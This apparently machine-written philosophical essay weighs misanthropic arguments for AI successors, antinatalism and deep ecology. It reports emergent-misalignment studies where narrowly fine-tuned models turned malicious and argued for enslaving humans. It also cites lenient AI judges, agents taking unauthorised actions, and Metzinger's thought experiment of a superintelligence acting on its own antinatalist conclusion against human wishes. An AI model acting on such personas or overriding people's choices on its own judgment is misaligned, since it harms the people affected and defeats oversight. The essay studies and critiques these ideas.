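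The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the agent's employer as a company that cared about people, animals and places. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The instructions didn't tell the agent what to book. Most of these models seem able to act on a concern for animals if somebody prompts them to.

Language models may not keep to their stated values under pressure. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (2026), Luong, Chen and colleagues asked seven models to take a position on an animal's welfare, then argued with them for three rounds, claiming, for example, that most people don't worry about such things or that higher standards would ruin farmers. The models held their positions best for pets, less well for wild animals, and worst for farmed animals. People often rank animals this way too, though the exact scores don't deserve much trust because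 the human experts who checked a sample of them disagreed a good deal with one another.

### Bad lessons that spread

Dietrich complains that ordinary people have a capacity for badness, even if most rarely act on it. Language models seem to have a similar capacity. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even produced arguments for enslaving humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training in one bad habit leads to many other kinds of bad behaviour.

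Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The researchers compared activity inside the model before and after the training and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious model behave better.

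Models may get such personas from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four other models and searched a million web documents for text that activated those patterns. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on the same content did after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. So the villains in human stories are probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

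Other work also counts against the simple theory that the model starts playing a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how models trained on insecure code and models playing eight toxic characters answered a questionnaire about moral values. None of the characters gave the same pattern of answers as the models trained on insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activity inside a model before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This suggests that the earlier training matters, though nobody yet knows exactly how.

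The researchers caused the bad behaviour on purpose, so these results don't show that ordinary chatbots are malicious. When Vetter and colleagues trained the same models on good advice, fewer than one answer in 200 was malicious. Wang and colleagues removed the effects of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Dietrich could fairly cite this as support for his view that engineers can correct machines more easily than teachers can correct people.

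But a model's good character is not very secure if a few hundred examples can make it good and a few thousand can make it bad. Human dispositions change slowly, which makes bad ones hard to correct but also protects good ones. Engineers also have to notice a fault before they can correct it, and Wang and colleagues describe this one as surprising. Outside such experiments, leading laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had taken unauthorised actions.

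### Poor judges of their own replacements

A misanthrope who wants AI successors has a problem, because if humans are too cruel and foolish to hold the future, they are also poor designers of whoever holds it next. Similarly, residents who want to abolish their town council because it is corrupt and incompetent would be unwise to let the same councillors choose who runs the town next.

A misanthrope who thinks humans are both cruel and foolish has two different problems to worry about. Cruel or selfish designers might build machines that serve their own company or nation at everyone else's expense. Dietrich should expect this, because he thinks people inherit a strong preference for their own group. Foolish designers might sincerely try to build something good and fail.

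Even if this objection is right, humans might still be able to make something better than themselves. People have built chess programs that can beat any human, and even a programmer who plays badly can see whether the program won. But someone with bad moral judgement would find it much harder to tell whether a machine's judgement is good, because they have to use their own to check.

Dietrich could reply that people often write better rules than they keep. He says our large brains let some people see how to extend our morality, and that we "aren't mean through and through". Thomas Jefferson owned slaves when he wrote that all men are created equal, and abolitionists later used his words against slavery. In the British survey of farming practices, people stated much higher standards than the ones they shop by. If engineers built machines to follow the stated standards, hens might have much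 better lives. The travel-agent experiment also supports this reply, because a short description of a company's values changed what the models booked.

I think this is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the problem. People can't write rules against wrongs they don't recognise, and even when they do recognise a wrong, somebody has to want the better rule enough to accept what it costs. A company that earns commission on bullfight tickets has a reason to leave animals out of its instructions, just as a shopper who disapproves of cages has a reason to buy the cheaper eggs. Some models also don't follow such rules well. Even with the ethical instructions, GPT-4.1 made harmless bookings only 54% of the time.

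A misanthrope might say instead that a few good designers would be enough. Most people couldn't design a safe bridge, but a bridge is safe if its engineers were competent. Very few people build the most advanced AI, so most of humanity could be wicked without making the machines wicked.

This reply works only if the right few people are in charge. Investors, governments and customers strongly influence who builds AI, and a misanthrope has no reason to expect them to choose well. Good people also disagree about ethics. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements on difficult cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated its trainer's opinions. If a small group designed our successors in this way, the group's mistakes might last as long as the successors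 did.

The reply also weakens the charge against humanity. If some people are wise and kind enough to design our replacements, perhaps they could help us govern ourselves instead. The misanthrope can answer that designers only have to succeed once, whereas good government has to continue for ever. That is an advantage only if the good designers build the machines first, and rivals who worry less about ethics may finish sooner.

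Finally, the first machines might not need to be very good, because AIs could improve one another. Each generation could find faults in the next that humans had missed.

But machines can also pass on their faults. Vetter and colleagues found that text written by one model could make a different model malicious, even though the human documents the text was based on did not reliably do so. Machines may also judge one another too leniently. Luong and colleagues used language models to score, from 0 to 1, how well other models kept to their positions on animal welfare. In the sample that human experts checked, the automatic scores were on average 0.27 higher than the experts' scores, partly because the judge model was more lenient with vague answers. Judges like this could approve successive generations of machines that were no better than the ones before.

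Machines would need fairly good moral judgement before we could rely on them to improve it. If AIs improved one another, later generations might become far better than us or far worse, depending on whether the first had such judgement. Letting them do so doesn't by itself make a good result more likely.

### When misanthropy weakens its own case

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let h be the value of a future that humans keep. Let s be the value of a future with good successors, after subtracting any environmental damage the machines do, and let b be its value with bad successors. If p is the chance that the successors turn out good, the expected value of replacing humanity is ps + (1 − p)b. This is an average of the good and bad results, weighted by how likely each is. Replacement is better only if

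ps + (1 − p)b > h.

Suppose good successors would be worth 100 and bad ones 0, the same as an empty universe. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, since nobody knows the real values.

Anna thinks fairly well of people. She values a human future at 60 and trusts engineers enough to put the chance of good successors at 0.7. She therefore values replacement at 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is 10 more than the human future.

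Ben thinks people are cruel and foolish, and values a human future at only 40. His low opinion of humanity would make the case for replacement much stronger if he shared Anna's estimate of 0.7, because replacement would then be worth 30 more than the human future. But Anna chose 0.7 because she trusts the engineers, and Ben doesn't. If he puts the chance at 0.3 instead, replacement is worth only 30, and he should prefer the human future.

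| | Human future (h) | Chance of good successors (p) | Value of replacement | Gain from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 0.7 | 70 | +10 |
| Ben, using Anna's estimate | 40 | 0.7 | 70 | +30 |
| Ben, using his own estimate | 40 | 0.3 | 30 | −10 |

A darker view of humanity weakens the case for replacement if it lowers p × (s − b) by more than it lowers h. Ben's h is 20 lower than Anna's, but his lower p makes replacement worth 40 less to him. If bad successors could be worse than nothing, for example by spreading something like factory farming to other planets, p matters even more. With b at −100, replacement is worth 40 to Anna and −40 to Ben, so both should keep humanity.

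Ben might object that his two estimates needn't fall together. The value of a human future depends on billions of people over thousands of years, whereas the chance of good successors may depend on a few hundred people over a few decades. He could think badly of humanity in general but well of those few hundred. With b at 0, he would need to put the chance above 0.4 to favor replacement. He may be able to defend such a figure, but only with evidence about the designers and their methods, which humanity's crimes don't provide.

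It also matters why someone has a low opinion of human life. The hospice doctor thinks pain outweighs pleasure in almost every life, but this gives her no reason to think engineers are wicked or incompetent. Her pessimism lowers h without lowering p, so it strengthens the case for replacement. This helps Shiller when he complains about joint pain and failing memories, but not when he complains that we are callous and cruel. The problem is much more serious for Dietrich, who rests almost his whole case on human wickedness. Someone whose main complaint is that people are irrational may be in the worst position, because building a safe successor is an extremely difficult technical task.

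The most extreme misanthropes can escape the objection. Someone who thinks the human future is worse than nothing, say −20, should prefer any successors to humans if the worst they could be worth is 0. But if bad successors could be worth −100, he should prefer successors only if the chance of good ones is above 0.4. An empty world, worth 0, would also be better than the human future, and successors would improve on it only if they had a better than even chance of being good. If he puts that chance at 0.3, as Ben does, he should want humanity to die out without successors.

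## Antinatalism: the same charge without an heir

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least presumptively wrong, to bring new people into existence. If everyone acted on it, humanity would die out in a little over a century. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, makes much the same charges against humanity as Dietrich but doesn't want humanity to have a successor.

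### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, reasons as follows:

1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and will probably go on doing so.
2. Humans are such a species.
3. We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty holds unless something important enough outweighs it. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you should go, but not if your daughter has just broken her arm. Benatar thinks the duty not to create humans is "very rarely if ever defeated".

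Premise 1 doesn't permit anyone to kill humans or stop other people from having children. Some critics nevertheless compare antinatalists to ecofascists, who would force humanity into extinction for the sake of nature. Benatar told The Ethics Centre that the comparison doesn't trouble him, just as people who oppose smoking needn't be troubled that the Nazis opposed it too.

Premise 1 requires only a high enough chance that a new human will do serious harm, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* explains, so it can hold even if not every human is dangerous. Benatar imagines people who breed a species of animal as destructive as humans are. Nearly everyone would condemn the breeders, and he thinks we should apply the same standard to our own species. Unlike the breeders, parents can teach a child not to harm others, and most of them are replacing people who will die rather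 than adding a new danger to the world. But neither difference protects farm animals if the child grows up to eat as much meat as everyone else.

For premise 2, Benatar cites genocide, torture, pollution and the slaughter of animals, as well as everyday faults such as breaking promises. He treats smoking, drunk driving and the success of advertising as signs that we are "an amazingly stupid species". He estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. The harm to animals is enough to support premise 2, even if people treat one another better than he thinks.

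This argument needs less evidence than Dietrich's. It doesn't matter whether people inherit their cruelty or learn it, as long as the harm will probably continue. Benatar also doesn't have to show that anyone could build something better. If humanity reformed, premise 2 would become false and the duty would lapse.

Benatar has to show that people rarely do enough good to outweigh the harm they cause, and he puts the burden of proof on those who want children. The good would have to make up for harm to animals and the environment as well as to other people, and he doubts that saving two lives makes up for even one murder. He also does not count benefits to future generations, because those people would not exist if everyone followed the duty not to have children.

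This refusal looks one-sided. Most of the chickens that future humans would farm won't exist either if humanity dies out, yet Benatar counts their suffering. He can reply that we have a reason to prevent miserable lives, but that it isn't bad if happy lives never begin. Most people accept the first claim. The second is more controversial, and it is central to his better-known argument against having children.

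### The harm to the child

Benatar's asymmetry argument concerns what a child will suffer, not what the child will do to others, so it would apply even if humans never harmed anyone. He claims that pain is bad and pleasure is good. He also claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm if the life will contain any pain. He allows that most lives are worth continuing once they have begun, so he doesn't think that people should kill themselves.

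The asymmetry seems to explain some common opinions. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would live in agony, but they don't think anyone has a duty to have happy children. We are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher David DeGrazia explains our duties more simply. He suggests that our duties not to harm are much stronger than our duties to benefit, and that people's freedom to decide whether to have children also counts.

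The asymmetry also has a consequence that is very hard to accept. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, imagines a man called Antony who would live in bliss until the end of the universe, apart from one mild headache on his 18th birthday. His existence would make nobody else worse off. Benatar's asymmetry implies that Antony's life is not worth starting. Van Niekerk (2022), in *Can human extinction be morally desirable?*, similarly objects that on Benatar's view no amount of good could justify any pain, however small. Benatar could reply that if nobody creates Antony, there is no Antony to feel sorry for. This is true, but most people would sooner give up the asymmetry than agree that one headache makes Antony's life not worth starting.

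Elizabeth Harman, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, objects in effect that the absence of pain may be good impersonally but can't be good for someone who doesn't exist. Benatar replies that we can compare two possible worlds, one with the person and one without, and judge both by the interests the person has in the world where he exists.

Smyth argues in *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?* that this reply makes the argument irrelevant to most parents. A couple thinking about having a baby wonder whether they are ready, whether they could look after it and how it would affect their relationship, not which of two possible worlds is better. Benatar hasn't shown that they should be asking that question.

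People don't always ask the questions they should. If a couple learn that any child they have would inherit a painful and fatal disease, they have a strong reason to hesitate, and they can see it without ranking worlds. Smyth agrees that parents can act on a reason like this. His objection is much stronger when the child would probably be glad to be alive, because the parents then can't find anything in the child's life that would make them regret having the child.

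### One couple and a whole species

Smyth's *Nothing Personal* raises a related objection to the misanthropic argument. When critics point out that people have been growing less violent towards one another for centuries, Benatar answers that the population has grown enormously and that total suffering is what matters. Smyth replies that a couple creates only one human, who adds an insignificant amount to the total. He thinks Benatar assumes that people should do whatever would reduce suffering if others did the same, a rule many philosophers reject. The couple may also have strong personal reasons to have a child, since a birth can bring them closer to each other and to their families.

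Benatar has a better answer than the rule. 1,690 animals is a tiny fraction of all those that humans kill, but it is still a lot. If a man's hobby killed that many, nobody would excuse him because farms kill far more. So a couple can ignore humanity's total and consider the harm their own child is likely to do.

But they can also think about how to change it. They might bring the child up as a vegan. Big Think, in an article on Benatar's case, notes that vegans damage the environment too. They do, but a vegan is responsible for far fewer deaths on farms, so the case against having a child is weaker if she will stay vegan, though the parents can't be sure that she will.

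Benatar accepts that a child might do more good than harm, but he doubts that parents can know this in advance. This is a good reply to a couple who hope their daughter will invent a cheap substitute for meat. It is a weaker reply to a couple who expect her to become something like a nurse, because they are going by what people usually do, as he is. They disagree with him about how to weigh the good she does her patients against the harm to the chickens she eats.

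Without an agreed way to do that, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Benatar can point out that someone who wants to store explosives in his garage has to show that it is safe. But many people think having children is too important to a couple for them to need anyone else's permission. Benatar agrees that the law should not force anyone to use contraception, but that doesn't show that the couple are doing nothing wrong.

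### Sauchelli's collective duty

Sauchelli tries to solve the problem of the single couple by starting with a duty that everyone shares. He defines a "supreme evil" as an event so bad that it makes human existence bad overall, even if it is accompanied by any number of good things of the kinds now available to humanity. His examples include the Holocaust and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. He doesn't think any number of symphonies or sips of lemonade could make up for millions dying in torment. Supreme evils also add up, so two are worse than one. We can't undo past ones, but we can try not to add to them.

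He then argues that we have a collective responsibility to stop the procreation of any species that suffers and causes supreme evils, and that this includes humans. His conclusion is more demanding than Benatar's because it gives people a reason to organise and campaign as well as to avoid having children themselves.

Pallies (2024) objects in *Pessimism and procreation* that having children would often be permissible even if life were bad for us, because our children will probably approve of having been created. In Pallies's example, as Sauchelli describes it, a man thinks of waking his wife to show her the funny position their newborn is sleeping in. She would be better off asleep, but he knows she would approve, so it seems fine to wake her. Sauchelli replies that Stalin would also have approved of his own existence, and that this is no reason to create a Stalin. Most children won't become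 dictators, but he thinks each of them helps to continue a species that will almost certainly commit more atrocities.

Sauchelli explains how strangers can share a duty by imagining people who come upon a car crash. They can free the victim only by working together, so each has a duty to help. He takes three conditions for such duties from the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher. Acting together must be possible and fairly easy, everyone must be able to see what to do, and nobody should have to make a disproportionate sacrifice. He thinks not having children meets all three, since contraception is simple and a childless life can be just as rewarding.

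It is doubtful whether it meets the first. Each person may find it easy to avoid having children, but, as with Shiller's voluntary withdrawal, some people would still have them. Those people would probably include the militias that commit massacres, so the atrocities might continue. Sauchelli notes that people can have a reason not to contribute to an evil even when their contribution makes no difference. But that reason is much weaker than the one the strangers at the car crash have, because their help would save someone's life.

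There would also be fewer and fewer young people to look after the old. Sauchelli replies that the duty to stop having children comes with a duty to make the decline as painless as possible, perhaps with future technology. On this view, machines might care for the last humans without succeeding them.

Sauchelli says in a footnote that he doesn't believe we should end humanity, and that he will criticise the position if his two children leave him enough time to write. So nobody can dismiss his argument by saying that he hates people.

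### What antinatalists should think of AI successors

Benatar applies the asymmetry to every being that can suffer, not just humans. According to *The case for anti-natalism*, Farsight's interview with him, bringing sentient life into existence is always immoral. A conscious AI successor that could feel even slight pain would therefore be in Antony's position, however much bliss it enjoyed.

The asymmetry would not count against creating a successor that could feel joy but never suffered. It would not count in favour either, because nobody would miss the joy if the successor never existed. Faggella and Shiller want successors largely because their lives could be so good, but an antinatalist who accepts the asymmetry thinks this is no reason to create them. A successor that felt nothing would also avoid the objection, but Faggella wants conscious successors.

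The misanthropic argument has different consequences because it concerns what a species does. It counts against building any successor that would probably do great harm. Engineers who built machines as destructive as humans would be much like the breeders in Benatar's example. But the argument gives no reason to object to a successor that harmed nobody, even if it was miserable. Machine successors also lack humans' long record of harm, so an antinatalist would have to rely on forecasts. The AI travel agents that readily booked bullfights would give him some reason to worry.

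Someone who accepts the misanthropic argument and rejects the asymmetry could therefore agree with Dietrich. She could decide not to have children and still help build a harmless machine to succeed us. Benatar would see no point in the machine. Dietrich wants it to carry on art and science, but Benatar thinks that nobody would be left to miss them, and that other things being equal, the sooner humanity dies out, the more suffering we avoid.

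Dietrich and Benatar disagree about whether there would be anything wrong with a world that had nobody in it. If there would be, a misanthrope has a reason to want a successor; otherwise, building one would only risk more suffering. They could agree about every atrocity in history and still disagree about this, so evidence of human cruelty can't settle it.

Sauchelli's argument seems to leave successionists slightly more room to reply. He defines supreme evils by the kinds of good humanity can have now, so perhaps a successor could have new kinds of good, like those Faggella hopes for, that would make up for these evils. But someone who thinks no symphony makes up for the Holocaust is unlikely to think a better one would.

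### The machine that advises us not to exist

The philosopher Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that becomes an antinatalist. It knows far more than we do, and we accept it as an authority on ethics as well as science. It is benevolent, respects our interests and still has the values we gave it.

The machine studies conscious creatures and finds that they suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never contain more good than bad. It notices that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and that people think it more important to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. It infers that, without knowing it, we care most about reducing suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that future conscious beings on Earth would be better off never existing. It expects us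 to disagree because evolution has given us what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to go on living, and it decides to act benevolently on its own conclusion.

Metzinger doesn't say exactly what his machine does next, but he says that antinatalists generally don't want to kill anyone. The machine doesn't condemn humanity either, so, like the hospice doctor, it is pessimistic but not misanthropic.

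He says the scenario is not a prediction and does not assign it a probability. He wants to show that a superior moral mind could conceivably reach antinatalism out of compassion, which differs from the familiar problem of a machine whose goals conflict with our interests. He also hopes the scenario will make people think harder about their moral intuitions and why they want to go on existing.

The scenario shows that this is conceivable, but it is not evidence that antinatalism is true. Metzinger stipulates that the machine "knows" that suffering predominates, then points out that this premise might be false in reality. He adds that meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make it false, and that the machine might help redesign our brains so that our lives became good overall. He thinks wild animals would go on suffering even then.

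The machine's reasoning about urgency is also open to question. A family whose kitchen is on fire should deal with the fire before planning a holiday. That doesn't mean avoiding fires matters more to them than everything else in their lives, or that they would have been better off without a kitchen.

Gloor makes the fullest objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He sees many reasons to give priority to reducing suffering and thinks the idea of existence bias has substantial merit, but he doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine learned our values from our choices, it would conclude that we value staying alive and would never treat this as a bias. If it tried to work out what we would want after better reflection, its designers would first have to decide what counts as better. The machine's antinatalism might therefore reflect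 its designers' assumptions rather than superior insight.

Gloor also objects that the machine considers only how people feel. A woman might spend ten unhappy years writing a novel and think they were well spent. This need not mean she has underestimated her unhappiness, because she cares about the book as well as how she felt while writing it.

Metzinger has long argued that nobody should try to create conscious machines, because doing so might greatly increase the suffering in the universe. He considers it an open question whether anyone could build a self-conscious AI that reliably never suffered, and he wants governments to fund research on it. Until that question is settled, his position is nearly the opposite of Faggella's.

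The scenario is also awkward for successionists who trust machines because they expect machines to be wiser than us. Metzinger thinks that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. So the successor Dietrich hopes for might decide not to go on existing. Dietrich could insist that the machine was mistaken, but he would then be trusting his own moral judgement over that of a machine he wanted to replace us because its judgement was better.

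## Deep ecology and the charge of ecological destruction

Deep ecology, an environmental philosophy begun by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, holds that non-human life has value independent of its use to humans. If humanity died out, a deep ecologist would be glad that foxes and rabbits lived on, even though the foxes would still eat the rabbits. Benatar's asymmetry implies that it would be better if neither animal had ever been born. Deep ecologists accept the charge that people are destroying the natural world, and critics often suspect them of wanting people gone. But by deep ecologists' own principles, the loss of humanity would be a loss too.

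### Fewer people, not none

In *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement. A Summary*, Naess (1973) described two environmental movements. Shallow ecologists fight pollution and resource depletion, mainly to keep people in rich countries healthy and prosperous. Deep ecologists join that fight, but also think other living things have an equal right "to live and blossom". Naess wrote that this equality holds only "in principle", because nobody can live without some killing and exploitation.

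He opposed the destruction of human tribes and cultures as much as that of seals and whales, and he wanted more local self-government and an end to class divisions. He also worried that anti-pollution equipment might make necessities more expensive and so widen the gap between rich and poor.

In April 1984, Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions went camping in Death Valley and condensed fifteen years of thinking into a platform of eight principles. Naess and Sessions (1984), in *Basic Principles of Deep Ecology*, hoped that people of different philosophies and religions could accept them. In brief:

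1. Human and non-human life both have value in themselves, and the value of the non-human world doesn't depend on its usefulness to people.
2. The richness and diversity of life also have value in themselves.
3. Humans have no right to reduce this diversity except to satisfy vital needs.
4. Human life and cultures could flourish with a substantially smaller population, and non-human life needs one in order to flourish.
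5. Humans interfere too much with the non-human world, and the situation is getting worse.
6. Economic, technological and ideological policies must therefore change.
7. People should care more about the quality of life and less about an ever higher standard of living.
8. Anyone who accepts these points has a duty to help bring about the changes.

The first principle is hard to reconcile with wanting humanity to die out, because it holds that human life is valuable in itself. The fourth calls for fewer people but gives no target, and wanting even a much smaller population doesn't imply wanting extinction. Naess and Sessions expected the reduction to take time, and they mentioned the debate over which measures were consistent with human rights.

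They also warned that the longer people waited, the more drastic the measures would have to be. Since then, the world's population has grown from under five billion to over eight billion. They didn't explain what those measures might be or who would impose them, so critics have some reason to worry.

Naess and Sessions left "vital need" vague on purpose, to allow for differences in climate and ways of life. Some Arctic peoples, for example, now need snowmobiles. This vagueness makes the third principle humane but hard to apply, since an office worker in Phoenix could claim that air conditioning is a vital need too. They also blamed some people more than others, because they thought each person in an industrial society does far more damage than a person in a poor country. They would hardly condemn a subsistence farmer who burns almost no fuel.

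None of the eight principles is a judgment of human character. Deep ecologists can believe that people take far too much without believing they are wicked, so they need not be misanthropes in Kidd's sense or Svoboda's.

### The man and the snake

Much of the suspicion comes from another environmental philosophy, the land ethic of the American forester Aldo Leopold. He thought an act was right if it tended to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals.

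The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, the land ethic's best-known defender, wrote in 1980 that the extent of misanthropy in modern environmentalism might measure "the degree to which it is biocentric", or centred on life rather than on people. In a passage reproduced in *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008), he gave the example of the writer Edward Abbey, who had said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake. Callicott suggested this might be Abbey's dramatic way of saying there were far too many people.

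Callicott's "misanthropy" ranks lives by scarcity, which is chilling but isn't a moral verdict on anyone either. Someone who saves a snake instead of a man because the snake's species is rare need not think the man has done anything wrong. If a few hundred humans and several billion snakes were left, the same reasoning would favour the man.

The land ethic could still have terrible consequences. If wardens may shoot deer to protect a forest, it seems inconsistent to spare humans, who do forests more harm. The philosopher William Aiken, a critic of the land ethic, took it to imply that humans have a duty to eliminate 90% of their own number. In 1983, the philosopher Tom Regan called the view "environmental fascism".

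Regan did not defend humanity's record, since he wanted to abolish animal farming and animal experiments. In his preface to a later edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) holds that nobody may deliberately harm one individual for the sake of the combined benefits to others. He applies this principle to every "subject-of-a-life", a being that has beliefs, memories and feelings and whose life matters to it, so it protects deer as well as hunters.

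Callicott (1998), in *‘Back Together Again’ Again*, called his 1980 essay "infamous" and repudiated many of its conclusions. In *The Land Ethic*, he agrees that an ethic with the consequences Aiken describes would be monstrous, but argues that Leopold was adding to our older duties, not replacing them. In his view, people who accept duties to the land still have to respect human rights, just as a woman who becomes a citizen of a republic still has to look after her children.

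When duties conflict, Callicott uses two rules. Duties to older and closer communities come first, but duties that protect stronger interests can override them. He would therefore stop loggers from cutting down an ancient forest and wiping out the spotted owl, because the species' survival outweighs the loggers' jobs, and the loggers could be compensated. If the choice were between felling millions of old trees and killing thousands of loggers, he would save the loggers.

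The second rule leaves some room for doubt. Callicott illustrates it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Callicott thinks the man should go, even though he might die, because the existence of France is at stake and his mother would suffer only despair. If a country's survival can justify risking a young man's life, it isn't obvious why a forest's survival could never justify risking a logger's. Callicott could say that human communities come first, but the second rule is meant to override the first.

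Even so, Callicott had moved a long way from Abbey's remark that he would rather kill a man than a snake. In 1998 he complained that Regan was too impartial between humans and other animals. Regan needed an argument to explain why people in an overcrowded lifeboat should throw out a dog rather than a child, and Callicott found it repugnant even to treat this as a serious question.

Naess's own answer to the charge of fascism was to keep away from Leopold's land ethic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), he was wary of its supposed totalitarian implications, although American writers sometimes merged his ideas with Leopold's. In the 1980s, he also replaced the equal right to live with the weaker claim that human and non-human flourishing both have value.

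Some activists were still misanthropic. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the ecocentrism of radical groups such as Earth First!, which put the whole living world ahead of people, sometimes turned into misanthropy. In the 1980s, Dave Foreman, one of the group's founders, suggested letting Ethiopians starve so that nature could find its own balance. He later apologised. In 1987, the group's journal published an article under the pseudonym Miss Ann Thropy that welcomed AIDS as a check on population. The platform did not support such views, but the people who held them evidently felt comfortable in the movement.

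Love of nature can also accompany much worse politics. Zimmerman (2004), in *Ecofascism*, introduces a German conservationist, Walter Schoenichen, who wanted sustainable industry, national parks and an end to man-made extinctions. Zimmerman reveals only afterwards that one of the books he has been citing is called *Nature Protection in the Third Reich*. Schoenichen's fascism came from his beliefs about race and the German homeland, and it is incompatible with Naess's opposition to domination by any group. But a nationalist can adopt the conservation goals and ignore Naess's politics.

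A more likely danger today is that poor people will lose their land to preserve wilderness that rich people admire. The encyclopedia also discusses the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha, who accuses some western conservation groups of helping to dispossess poor and indigenous people. Conservationists could move villagers out of a park without hating anybody.

### People who do want humanity gone

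Les Knight, a teacher in Oregon, founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991. Its motto is "May we live long and die out." Supporters want people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover, and they reject killing and compulsion. Someone could join without condemning anybody, because they thought humans meant well but had become so numerous and clever that they harmed everything else.

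Naess and Sessions would disagree with Knight about whether the last few million people should disappear. A population that small could do little damage to the planet, and its disappearance would make life less diverse. Knight replies that as long as any couples can breed, human numbers could grow again. They could, since everyone alive today descends from a much smaller population. But this is an argument for keeping numbers low, and it supports extinction only if people could never keep them low.

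Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher in Cambridge, also wants humans to stop reproducing. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), she argues that people should give up using animals and care for the humans and other creatures already alive. She objects above all to the belief that humans are exceptional and may therefore use everything else. She would have little reason to welcome Dietrich's machines, because he wants them to preserve the intelligence he thinks makes humans special.

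The American philosopher Todd May is less certain. In a 2018 New York Times essay, he suggested that human extinction might be a tragedy and might also make the world better. He argued that people torment farm animals, destroy habitats and heat the climate, but also produce and appreciate art and science as no other animal can. He asked how many human lives we would sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and then how much animal suffering we should accept for the same purpose. He did not want anyone now alive to die. In his book *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), he weighs the same considerations without reaching a simple verdict.

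The question about Shakespeare has less force than it seems to, because staging *Hamlet* doesn't require animals to suffer. Audiences had been watching the play for about 350 years before factory farming became widespread. May's comparison makes extinction look attractive only if people can't keep the plays without factory farming.

Another difference is that May counts the suffering of individual animals, while the deep ecologists care mostly about species and ecosystems. Callicott points out that the easiest way to save a rare plant is often to kill the feral animals that threaten it. He would kill them, but Regan would object on behalf of the animals. If humans disappeared, the factory farms would close, but wild animals would go on dying of hunger and parasites. Someone who wanted to end animal suffering might therefore be drawn to replacing wild animals with happier creatures, an idea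 Shiller raises in a footnote, but a deep ecologist would consider that a catastrophe.

Deep ecologists don't think the world's value depends on minds, so they see no need for a successor to preserve it. In 1973, the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before he died. Nobody would be left to miss the forests, but the destruction still seems wrong, and Routley concluded that nature has value apart from its use to humans. Naess and Sessions agreed, and quoted an earlier paper by Regan to explain that this value is "independent of any awareness, interest, or appreciation" by a conscious being.

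Callicott disagrees, because he thinks value requires a valuer. This might give an ecologist a reason to want AI successors, so that somebody would be left to care about the forests, but it isn't a strong one, because people can value things that will outlast them. A woman who plants an oak can care about the tree as it will be in 300 years.

### Lovelock's reason for machines to protect the Earth

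The British scientist James Lovelock made the best-known ecological case for machine heirs. He had become famous for the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), which came out around his hundredth birthday, he predicted that electronic beings would soon design and improve themselves, and would think up to 10,000 times faster than we do. He expected them to protect the living world, for the following reasons:

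1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter.
2. Living things help to keep the Earth cool, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. A much hotter Earth would be dangerous for electronic life as well as for ours.
4. The new beings would therefore want to preserve the living system that cools the planet.

Lovelock was proud of what humans had come to understand about the universe, and he thought that by producing AI successors we would make up for the harm we had done to the Earth. His wish for successors did not come from contempt for people. His view requires only that the machines be sensible, a much less demanding assumption than Dietrich's expectation that they would spare nature because they were good.

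Computers work better when they are cool, and their owners spend a lot of money cooling them, but they don't necessarily need a cool planet. They could run near the poles, deep in the sea or away from the Earth. Even if they needed a cool planet, they might not need a living one, because they could put mirrors in orbit to block some of the sunlight. They would have plenty of time to work out how, since the Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years. By Lovelock's own estimate of their speed, they could do a million years' worth of human thinking in a century.

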